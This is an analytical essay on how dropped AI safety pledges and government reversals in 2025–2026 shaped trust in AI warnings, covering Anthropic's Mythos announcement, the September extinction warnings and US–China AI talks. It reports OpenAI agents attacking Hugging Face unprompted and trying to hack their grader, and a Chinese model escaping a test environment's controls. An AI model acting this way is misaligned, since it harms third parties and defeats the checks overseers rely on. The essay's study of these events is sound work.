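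The experiment with the overheard ambassador suggests that people rely less on conduct when they have more information. Once they knew his private opinion, the effect of his conduct fell by two thirds. Similarly, respondents who read a detailed scenario about Iran relied less on its past conduct than those who judged an unnamed country. An intelligence analyst who could read a company's internal messages would have less need to guess its beliefs from a dropped pledge. But few analysts can read such messages, and the rest are in much the same position as the public.

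Expertise does not necessarily make people more forgiving. An official who has negotiated with a company may remember a broken promise that the public never heard about, as the treaty partners in Schmidt's research seem to have done. Israeli politicians in an experiment on resolve responded to signals much as ordinary Americans did. This is some reason to expect officials and the public to have similar instincts, though the politicians were judging countries rather than companies.

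The participants also judged individuals or a public weather service, never a firm. People may find it easier to call one person a hypocrite than a company whose safety researchers, sales staff and founders want different things. Or they may expect a company to put profit first, which would make them less shocked when it drops a promise but slower to believe its next one. Until someone runs the experiment with an AI company, the best guess from these studies is that a dropped pledge lowers people's opinion of the company much more than it lowers support for what the company recommends.

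## How company warnings were received in 2026

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 and gave two sets of warnings over the next seven months. In April it warned that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was dangerously good at hacking. In September its staff and its chief executive warned of AI agents that could take over the internet, and of human extinction. Politicians, rival executives and bloggers responded in public, and their reactions are a rough test of whether dropping the commitment mattered.

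### What each view predicts

If the past-actions view holds for warnings, people who knew about the February change would have believed Anthropic less in April than in January. They would have mentioned the dropped promise when explaining their doubts, and those who had relied on it most would have been the most doubtful.

The current-calculus view must be adapted somewhat for warnings, because a warning's credibility, unlike a threat's, does not depend on the speaker's strength. In the adapted version, listeners consider what the company can know and what it gains if they believe it. They should accept a warning that outsiders can check and be wary of one that helps the company sell something, regardless of which promises the company has kept.

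Disbelief alone therefore supports neither view. A critic who calls a warning a sales pitch before a stock listing is judging it by the company's present interests, much as Press says leaders do. Better evidence comes from the reasons people gave and from cases where their reactions differed even though Anthropic's record was the same.

### The Mythos warning

On 7 April, six weeks after dropping the commitment, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company did not plan to release the model generally, but would give access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google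 and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) gave the technical evidence. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous best model had produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. But developers had repaired less than 1 percent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, and Anthropic could not describe the rest without helping attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

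Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing hashes of documents describing some of the flaws. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and it changes if anyone alters the document. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. Anyone could then confirm that Anthropic had the document in April and test whether the flaw was real. A company that had invented these flaws would have been exposed within months, and the prospect of such exposure is what deters lying in Sartori's model. The hashes could not confirm the total of several thousand flaws, so for that figure outsiders had to rely on Anthropic and its contractors, who had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the AI model's severity rating in 89 percent of them.

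The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, or about 20 hours of work for a person. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture it, in 3 of 10 attempts. However, the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would defeat a well-defended system. In May, a newer version captured the network in 6 of 10 attempts and captured a second network that the earlier version had failed to capture, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

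*That Mythos moment*, an account of the episode by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says governments thought they needed independent verification. The institute could supply it because it had been giving models the same kinds of hacking test since 2023. It was testing what the model could do, not whether Anthropic was honest. An allied government with its own test results had little need to consult the company's record, as the current-calculus view would predict.

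### Marketing or danger

Many people still thought the warning was marketing. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accused Anthropic on a podcast of using fear to promote its model. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he also saw the hype as a way to keep advanced AI in the hands of a select group. OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor, so Altman had an interest in playing the model down.

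*Against Credulous AI Hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that Anthropic published its claims without the model because the model wasn't ready and the company wanted excitement before its stock listing. The post responds to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who thought Anthropic had given up an enormous amount of revenue by holding the model back. Giving up that revenue would be a costly signal that Anthropic believed in the danger, but if it had nothing ready to sell, it gave up no revenue and sent no such signal. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the model was ready. Anthropic also had not given up all the revenue, because it planned to charge its partners once their free usage ran out.

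Others doubted the evidence. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, points out that AI models had been finding software flaws for years. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent on one well-known test, up from its predecessor's 66.6 percent, which he considers solid but incremental progress. The British results partly support him, since the older model already averaged 16 of the 32 steps and the new one averaged 22. But an attacker who stops halfway has not taken over the network, so gradual progress on the steps can suddenly change what an attacker can achieve.

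Some doubters also cited an experiment in which small, cheap models found the same flaws after researchers had picked out the relevant code. Finding that code is much of the work, although someone could compensate for a cheap model's weaknesses by running it over all the code.

Security specialists were more likely to believe Anthropic. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes their alarm. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, by the independent developer Willison (2026), supported the restriction the day it was announced. Specialists could assess the technical evidence better than most people, so they had less need to judge whether the company was trustworthy.

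Anthropic released a public model of the same class on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how soon the company was selling a version with safeguards after thinking that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic had written in April that it eventually wanted to release such models widely, once it could block their most dangerous outputs. The June release was consistent with that plan, so it need not mean, as a sceptic could conclude, that the danger had never been serious. But it also doesn't show that two months was long enough to repair the world's software.

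### What the authorities did in April

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury to make sure they knew about the risks and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* puts the number of chiefs at five, all from banks whose failure could endanger the financial system. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. He added that it was less dramatic than the headlines suggested because the bankers were already in town, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

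The Pentagon had recently declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted the company. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported in early May that the White House was now working on guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's new models despite that label, and was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before release. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so officials no longer had to rely on one company's claim that such models existed.

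These actions show that the February retreat did not stop officials from responding to Anthropic. They are weaker evidence that officials believed the company, because the precautions were cheap compared with the possible loss. Suppose a briefing and extra security work cost the banks $10 million and would prevent a $10 billion loss if the warning was true. The work is worth doing if the warning has more than a one in a thousand chance of being right, so officials who thought Anthropic was probably exaggerating would still have called the meeting.

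### The September warnings

The September warnings began on the 8th, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. In Coxon's view, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

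Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and had defended the clarity of the pause commitment in 2023, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to make superintelligent AI safe. The percentage was a personal estimate that nobody can check. By Morris's reasoning, the admission that Anthropic lacked a plan is more persuasive, because a company that sells itself on safety has little to gain from it.

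Four days later Amodei published his essay calling on the industry to slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded their work. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared what a more capable swarm with the same flaws could do.

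His evidence for the present danger therefore came partly from a rival's accident, which outsiders had investigated. His forecast of what might happen in 6 to 12 months was an extrapolation, so readers had to decide how much to trust his judgement. He knew some wouldn't, and mentioned that people had accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking self-serving regulations.

Amodei's rivals agreed with him almost at once. Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Elon Musk also responded favourably, and Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, includes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who agreed. On 23 September Altman attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI, as he and Amodei made their case in essays, posts and speeches.

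Altman had accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing five months earlier. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge by then, so dropping it cannot explain why he later changed his tone. He may have done so because OpenAI's own agents had since attacked Hugging Face, or because Amodei was now proposing limits for everyone instead of advertising a model that OpenAI lacked. Agreement between rivals would be stronger evidence if they did not share an interest in how governments regulate them.

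*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, examined the companies' interests, noting that both wanted to raise money through stock listings and influence policy before the midterm elections. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of extinction distracted people from existing dangers, such as military AI that already helps kill people. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models.

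Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his fears, since he was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Someone who holds the past-actions view would predict the same after February, though Karpf argues mainly from the company's incentives. He adds that nobody can read the essay neutrally, because whether readers find it responsible or see more salesmanship will depend on whether they already trust Amodei.

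Nate Soares, who has long warned about superintelligence, made almost the opposite complaint. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he objected that Amodei was not alarming enough. When the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon and said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Hubinger had answered the same question with a plain yes. People who heard both answers could reasonably wonder how serious Anthropic meant its warning to be.

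### Trump and Sacks

President Trump rejected the warnings. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reported that on 14 September he called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax and compared it to warnings about climate change. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI.

He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a criticism of their business sense, but it is a better argument for their sincerity, because a company that expected a rule to ruin it would be unlikely to request that rule for publicity. This argument does not answer the commercial critics, who expect the rules to help the companies that ask for them.

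*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how Trump grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. His adviser David Sacks has blamed AI alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September alarm was a coordinated operation tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chip sales would fall in an AI slowdown, agreed with Trump that people were too alarmed.

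The administration had acted on Anthropic's Mythos warning in April, when the company's record on safety pledges was no better. Different officials were speaking, but the requests also differed. The Mythos warning called for security work, which fitted the government's aims, whereas Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, which Trump thought would help China. Trump and Sacks attributed this unwelcome request to its backers' motives, as one would expect from Mercer's theory.

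A government also needed more confidence in the September warning than in the April one to justify acting on it. If slowing down would do a tenth as much harm as the feared disaster, a government has reason to do it only if it would cut the chance of that disaster by more than ten percentage points. In April, a one in a thousand chance was enough to justify the security work in the example. A government could therefore trust Anthropic equally on both occasions but act only in April.

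### The reasons people gave

The table groups twelve critics from the two episodes and the months between them by their main reasons. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a June essay, is the fullest criticism of the company's record. It contrasts Anthropic's pause commitment, made when the company was worth around $4 billion, with the self-graded goals that replaced it. Trent appears twice because he uses Anthropic's policy history to support his claim that the company uses existential risk as marketing.

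| Main reason for doubt | Critics |
|---|---|
| Broken commitments | Tech Trenches, Trent |
| Building what they say they fear | Kampmark, rahulxyz |
| Commercial interest | Altman in April, *Against Credulous AI Hype*, Karpf, Shoker, Trent |
| Political loyalty | Trump, Sacks |
| Doubt about the evidence | Newport, Huang |

Only two of the twelve, both independent technology commentators, made the abandoned safety policy a main part of their case. No politician or rival executive on the list did. The total rises to four if Kampmark and rahulxyz are counted as critics of the record in a broader sense. Five cited commercial interest, the most common reason.

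The categories are rough. Nobody says they reject a warning out of political loyalty, so that label is an inference from how Trump and Sacks connected the warnings to their opponents. Altman and Huang had their own commercial interests. The twelve are also not a random sample, and a collection of posts from AI safety forums would include many more complaints about the pledge.

Those complaints often come from people who accept the danger. Mowshowitz, who criticised the February change, is very worried about AI. In October, during a dispute between Amodei and the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, he returned to the company's conduct in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He credits the company with bold stands that required some sacrifice and calls other decisions deeply disappointing. He doubted that a leaked Anthropic draft of an AI law was better than nothing, because it would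 have overridden so much state law. Critics like him see the record as a reason to distrust the company's terms, but they would worry about AI even if Anthropic had never warned anyone.

This resembles Schmidt's finding that states party to an abandoned treaty became warier, while outsiders did not. The people who had taken the pause commitment most seriously remember it best. Some of the others may have been silent because they didn't know about the change, although Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* covered it the day after it happened.

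The count may also understate the record's influence. A critic who says Anthropic puts business first is describing its present interests, but may have formed that opinion when the company dropped its pledge. Argentina's officials had similarly judged Britain's interests from its past conduct.

In August, in remarks quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei called the problem "a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades. He said ordinary people suspected companies, governments and the technology industry of devising new ways to cheat them. He had an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that spread the blame, though he also accepted that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) likewise found that almost any version of the companies' message sounded suspicious. If they warn about catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars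 on development, critics hear hypocrisy or marketing. Even a company that had kept every pledge would face the same suspicion while it continued to develop AI.

### Public concern

Americans were uneasy about AI before either episode. In a June 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, half of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say so. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

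Those figures concern AI in general, and people can worry about jobs or privacy without believing that agents will take over the internet. Still, the figures make it unlikely that the public relied on Anthropic to decide whether to be concerned. Even a sharp rise in concern after September would not show that people believed Amodei's essay, because the Hugging Face attack alone could have frightened them.

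### The missing comparison

There is no direct evidence of how people would have received the same warnings from a company that had kept its pledge. Anthropic's main American competitors could not provide the comparison. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar promises, and these companies also had different models and products and gave different warnings.

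Comparing April with September helps only a little. Suppose the February change had lowered everyone's belief in Anthropic by ten percentage points. Altman could still have moved from scorn to agreement, and the administration from action to ridicule, for the other reasons already described. The drop would have affected both months equally, so the comparison could not reveal it. The comparison shows that factors other than Anthropic's record had large effects, but not whether the record had a smaller one.

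A better test would have been to ask the same people about an Anthropic warning shortly before and after 24 February, and about a similar warning from a company whose policy had not changed. Even then, many respondents would not have heard about the change. The two episodes still set a rough limit on the damage. In April, when outsiders could run their own tests and precautions required little sacrifice, a hostile government acted despite the dropped pledge. In September, Amodei was asking for a large sacrifice based on a forecast, so any loss of trust would have mattered much more.

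## Government reversals, and how allies and rivals read them

By the time Trump dismissed the September warnings, foreign governments had seen American AI safety policy change direction twice in less than three years. Trump dropped a predecessor's policy that he had campaigned against, whereas Amodei dropped his own company's promise.

### The American record

President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about them and share the results of their safety tests. His administration announced an AI Safety Institute days later. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) credits the administration with introducing the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which 193 countries supported, and with bringing senior American and Chinese officials together in Geneva to discuss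 AI. Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, also agreed to limit the role of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three weeks later, at an international AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States refused to sign the closing statement. The institute had joined allies in an international network for work on AI safety. In June the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

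American policy changed direction again in 2026. After Anthropic's warning about Mythos, the White House considered vetting new models before release, and in May and June the government resumed testing them. On 29 September Trump gathered technology executives at the White House to sign an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document. They agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards.

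The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so a company that ignores it may be embarrassed but won't be fined. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

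Several of the same companies had made voluntary commitments to Biden in 2023, an approach for which the Trump administration had shown little respect. In its July 2025 AI plan, the administration criticised vague "codes of conduct", a term that fits the code issued by the G7 group of large democracies in 2023. Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, told Kraus that the G7 code drew heavily on the companies' commitments to Biden. The 2026 accord therefore restored the voluntary part of Biden's policy, but not the legal duty to share test results.

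### Britain and the European Union

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration there that AI might cause catastrophic harm. Britain had already put £100 million into a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised legal requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but a year later it was still delaying the legislation. It had meanwhile published a plan for the opportunities AI offered, refused to sign the Paris statement, and renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The institute said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

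The institute kept testing models after its name changed. It tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in August a Chinese model, Kimi K3, got around the controls of one of the institute's test environments, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An observer would see a sharp retreat in the statements Britain signs but much more continuity in its testing of dangerous models.

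In early 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the rollout of the EU's AI Act. That November the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. The Act itself survived, and in September 2026 a Chinese survey of AI policy, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou Li 周力, 2026), described its rules as taking effect in stages.

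France changed its position before either Trump's election or the Paris summit. In 2022 it had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. About 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in arguing that the makers of such models should regulate themselves. Emmanuel Macron was president throughout. Kraus sees a more likely explanation in Mistral, a French AI company that raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been Macron's minister for digital affairs, and he warned that heavy compliance costs "could kill Mistral". France now had an AI company to protect, the sort of change in interests that Press would tell an observer to watch.

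| Government | Reversal | Change of leadership? | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Revoked the 2023 order and refused to sign in Paris | Yes, from Biden to Trump | Renewed model testing and a voluntary accord |
| United Kingdom | Refused to sign in Paris and delayed a promised law | Yes after Bletchley, but Labour delayed its own promise | An institute that tests models |
| European Union | Withdrew the liability law and proposed postponing other rules | No, Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission throughout | The AI Act, taking effect in stages |
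| France | Opposed binding rules it had itself proposed | No | The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which passed anyway |

A change of government therefore explains the American reversal far better than the European ones.

### What a change of government reveals

Revoking Biden's order did not show that either president had lied, since Biden presumably meant to keep it and Trump had said he would end it. In experiments by Renshon and colleagues, a leader's own record counted for more than a predecessor's. By that standard, foreigners should only partly hold the revocation against the US.

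A foreign government planning around an American commitment cares more about how long it will last than about whether the president who made it was sincere. Suppose the presidency changes party at half of all elections, and a new party drops its predecessor's AI commitments 80 percent of the time. A commitment then has a 60 percent chance of surviving one election and a 36 percent chance of surviving two. An ally whose joint testing programme needs eight years of American support would probably lose that support, even if every president were sincere.

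If American testers found in 2024 that a model could help someone make a weapon, that warning would still be true after the president left office. But official warnings become less informative when successive governments describe the same danger differently and no new evidence explains the difference. If one party always calls AI dangerous and the other always calls the danger exaggerated, foreigners can't learn anything about AI from an American statement on the subject, because it depends only on which party won the last election.

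Foreign observers learn more about a danger from a government's decision when it goes against that government's usual position. For example, an observer might think there is a 30 percent chance that new models pose a serious danger. A government keen on regulation would start testing the models with probability 0.95 if the danger is real and 0.7 if it isn't, so its decision to test raises the observer's estimate only to 37 percent. A government hostile to regulation would start testing with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it isn't, so its decision raises the estimate to 72 percent.

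The Trump administration's return to testing in 2026 looks like the second case, and foreign governments had reason to take it seriously. The return would be weaker evidence if the administration had other uses for early access to the models, such as helping its own hackers or gaining leverage over the companies. If there were a 40 percent chance that it would have tested harmless models for those reasons, the observer's belief would rise only to 39 percent.

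The same reversal also makes American promises harder to rely on, because a policy that has changed twice in three years may well change again. After the events of 2026, an ally could reasonably worry more about AI and be less willing to depend on the United States to deal with it.

### How Beijing describes American warnings

Chinese officials and commentators have mostly accepted American companies' claims about what their models can do, but have objected to the companies' motives and Washington's policies. On 13 September 2026, the minister for state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models, including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, might endanger the computer systems behind China's essential services, according to The Straits Times. Chen treated Mythos as a security problem, although Sam Altman had called Anthropic's account of it fear-based marketing.

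The Chinese minister had good reason to read Anthropic's warning differently from an American. American banks could take it as a reason to repair their software, but to him it meant that an American company had a tool for breaking into every major operating system. A rival can fully believe such a warning and, without trusting the company, respond by strengthening its own defences or building the same tool.

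Calls to slow down met more suspicion. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Anthropic's call as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Amodei's essay gave that reading some support by warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk", according to ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Someone in Beijing could conclude that he wanted to slow the race while the Americans were still ahead. That objection concerns Anthropic's present interests, so it would apply equally to a company that had kept all its promises.

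In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) discussed the incident in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"), a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Zhong accepts OpenAI's account, joking that someone turned themselves in within days but that the real culprit wasn't human. The commentary cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control entirely, as well as Yann LeCun's view that such fears are overblown. Zhong then criticizes American policy for following the market and neglecting safety, and presents the attack as an example of the result. Zhong also thinks Europe's strict rules hold back innovation.

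This argument does not depend on whether OpenAI keeps its pledges. The company gained little by admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face had its own evidence. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

Zhou sees a quarrel in Washington over who controls AI. Foreign media had reported that the American military used generative AI to select targets in Iran, yet the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic, a leading maker of such AI, a supply-chain risk. Zhou also says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent encouraged the largest AI companies to discuss placing about 5 percent of their shares in a vehicle the government would choose. This gives a reader in Beijing reason to doubt whether American officials who make a commitment can get the rest of the government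 and the companies to comply with it.

The gravest Chinese statement came on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan [青原], 2026), published in *Qiushi*, said that frontier models already showed signs of breaking free of human constraints. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid, self-reinforcing growth in ability, AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs (2026), who reports Sheehan's view in *Trump on superintelligence*, cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for a slowdown.

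Qing Yuan also blames the decline in trust between the great powers on "individual countries", evidently including the US, that have repeatedly imposed export controls, split the industry's supply chains, and bypassed the UN to form exclusive clubs. According to the essay, these actions have held up cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. Its complaints do not include the revoked executive order or the companies' abandoned pledges.

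Qing Yuan describes Chinese distrust of the United States spreading from trade and security into safety cooperation, which suggests that China doesn't judge American safety promises mainly by earlier ones. This resembles Schmidt's finding that countries leaving economic and security treaties lose cooperation elsewhere. Qing Yuan's essay is a public case for the Chinese position, so it may leave out grievances that officials hold and include some they hold only weakly.

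### Whether China's concern depends on American credibility

The dates allow a rough test of whether Chinese concern about AI depended on American credibility. If it did, it should have weakened in 2025, when Washington revoked its executive order on AI, declined to sign the Paris summit declaration and renamed its AI Safety Institute, but the public record shows that concern grew.

In September 2024, while Biden was still president, China's internet regulator oversaw a safety framework that explicitly mentioned loss of control. The framework said it could not rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for power. The regulator released an expanded version in September 2025, eight months after the American order was revoked. The new version said a sudden leap in intelligence would come before these behaviors, and it added a principle of "preventing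 loss of control". In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control", and the *Qiushi* essay followed in November. Eleven days later *Qiushi*'s website (求是网) repeated the essay's warning about human survival in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), although Trump had just spoken against global rules.

Rules for AI agents make the statements somewhat more credible. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and that leave final decisions to users. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments but don't place monitors inside companies, a step Anthropic has proposed. A government that thought the danger was entirely an American invention would have had less reason to write such guidelines, though the risk of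 agents deleting customers' files would be reason enough.

So China's concern depends partly on American evidence, but not on Washington keeping its promises. The Hugging Face attack involved American agents, Mythos is an American model, and Hinton did much of his best-known work outside China. Zhong would have had a weaker case if OpenAI had hidden the July attack. American companies can evidently influence Beijing's view of the danger by publishing incidents, whatever Beijing thinks of their commitments.

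A less flattering explanation for the pattern is that Washington's turn against safety rules gave China an opportunity to present itself as the responsible power, and Chinese officials may have spoken more gravely to take it. Beijing was already promoting the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it launched in Shanghai in 2026. China's warnings are open to the same doubts as Anthropic's, because its government is still racing to build better models. But this explanation is probably incomplete, because the 2024 framework appeared when the US still had a safety policy of its own.

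### An agreement to warn each other

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the agreement in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two governments also created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and scheduled an exchange for November. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese ministry continued to call it AI.

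The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts told CBS News that new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) noted that the leaders had left the competition over technology unresolved. Bessent said in November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment. He said either side should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). As of 17 November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

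Such a channel works only if the side receiving the call believes the caller. In a hypothetical case, software of American origin disrupts a Chinese power grid. Before any call, officials in Beijing think there is a 70 percent chance that an AI agent escaped by accident and a 30 percent chance that the Americans attacked on purpose. Washington would be 80 percent likely to call after an accident and 30 percent likely to call after an attack, to disguise what it had done. A call then raises Beijing's belief in an accident to 86 percent, and silence lowers it to 40 percent. The channel is therefore useful even between rivals who suspect each other of lying, because it gives them reason to be suspicious when no call comes.

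Here a poor safety record can make a warning easier to believe. A country known for strict controls would find it hard to explain how its agents had got loose. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, officials might reasonably put the chance of an accident at 90 percent before the US called, and the call would raise it to 96 percent. But the same record would make them less likely to believe the caller who claimed, a few minutes later, to have the agents back under control.

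On 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended, Trump rejected calls for closer cooperation. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", he told reporters, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also said the US would not be "putting on brakes". His remarks don't strictly contradict the agreement, since two countries can promise to report accidents without promising to slow down. But they signal to Beijing that the channel won't help limit the race.

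The November meeting was similarly confusing. On the 19th, in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A day later Trump said he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs points out that China's account is short and adds little detail.

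That last understanding resembles the one Xi had reached with Biden about nuclear weapons. Two American administrations that disagreed about nearly everything else in AI policy wanted similar assurances from the same rival, which suggests that a shared interest in avoiding accidental war matters more here than either side's record. Present interests also limit the agreement. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, so they will struggle to take aggressive action together.

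*携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), published on *Qiushi*'s website, recommends working around the distrust by beginning with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and building trust through projects that show results. Sobel's model gives a reason for caution, because a partner who meant to cheat on military AI would also behave well over flood forecasts. Joint projects could still be worthwhile for other reasons, since officials who have worked together on floods will at least know whom to call.

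### What allies have said, and what they have done

Allied governments have had more to lose from the American reversal, since they joined the testing network and negotiated the G7 code with the US. But public statements by European, British, Japanese or Korean officials about whether Washington can be trusted on AI safety are hard to find, so most claims about allies' views are inferred from their actions.

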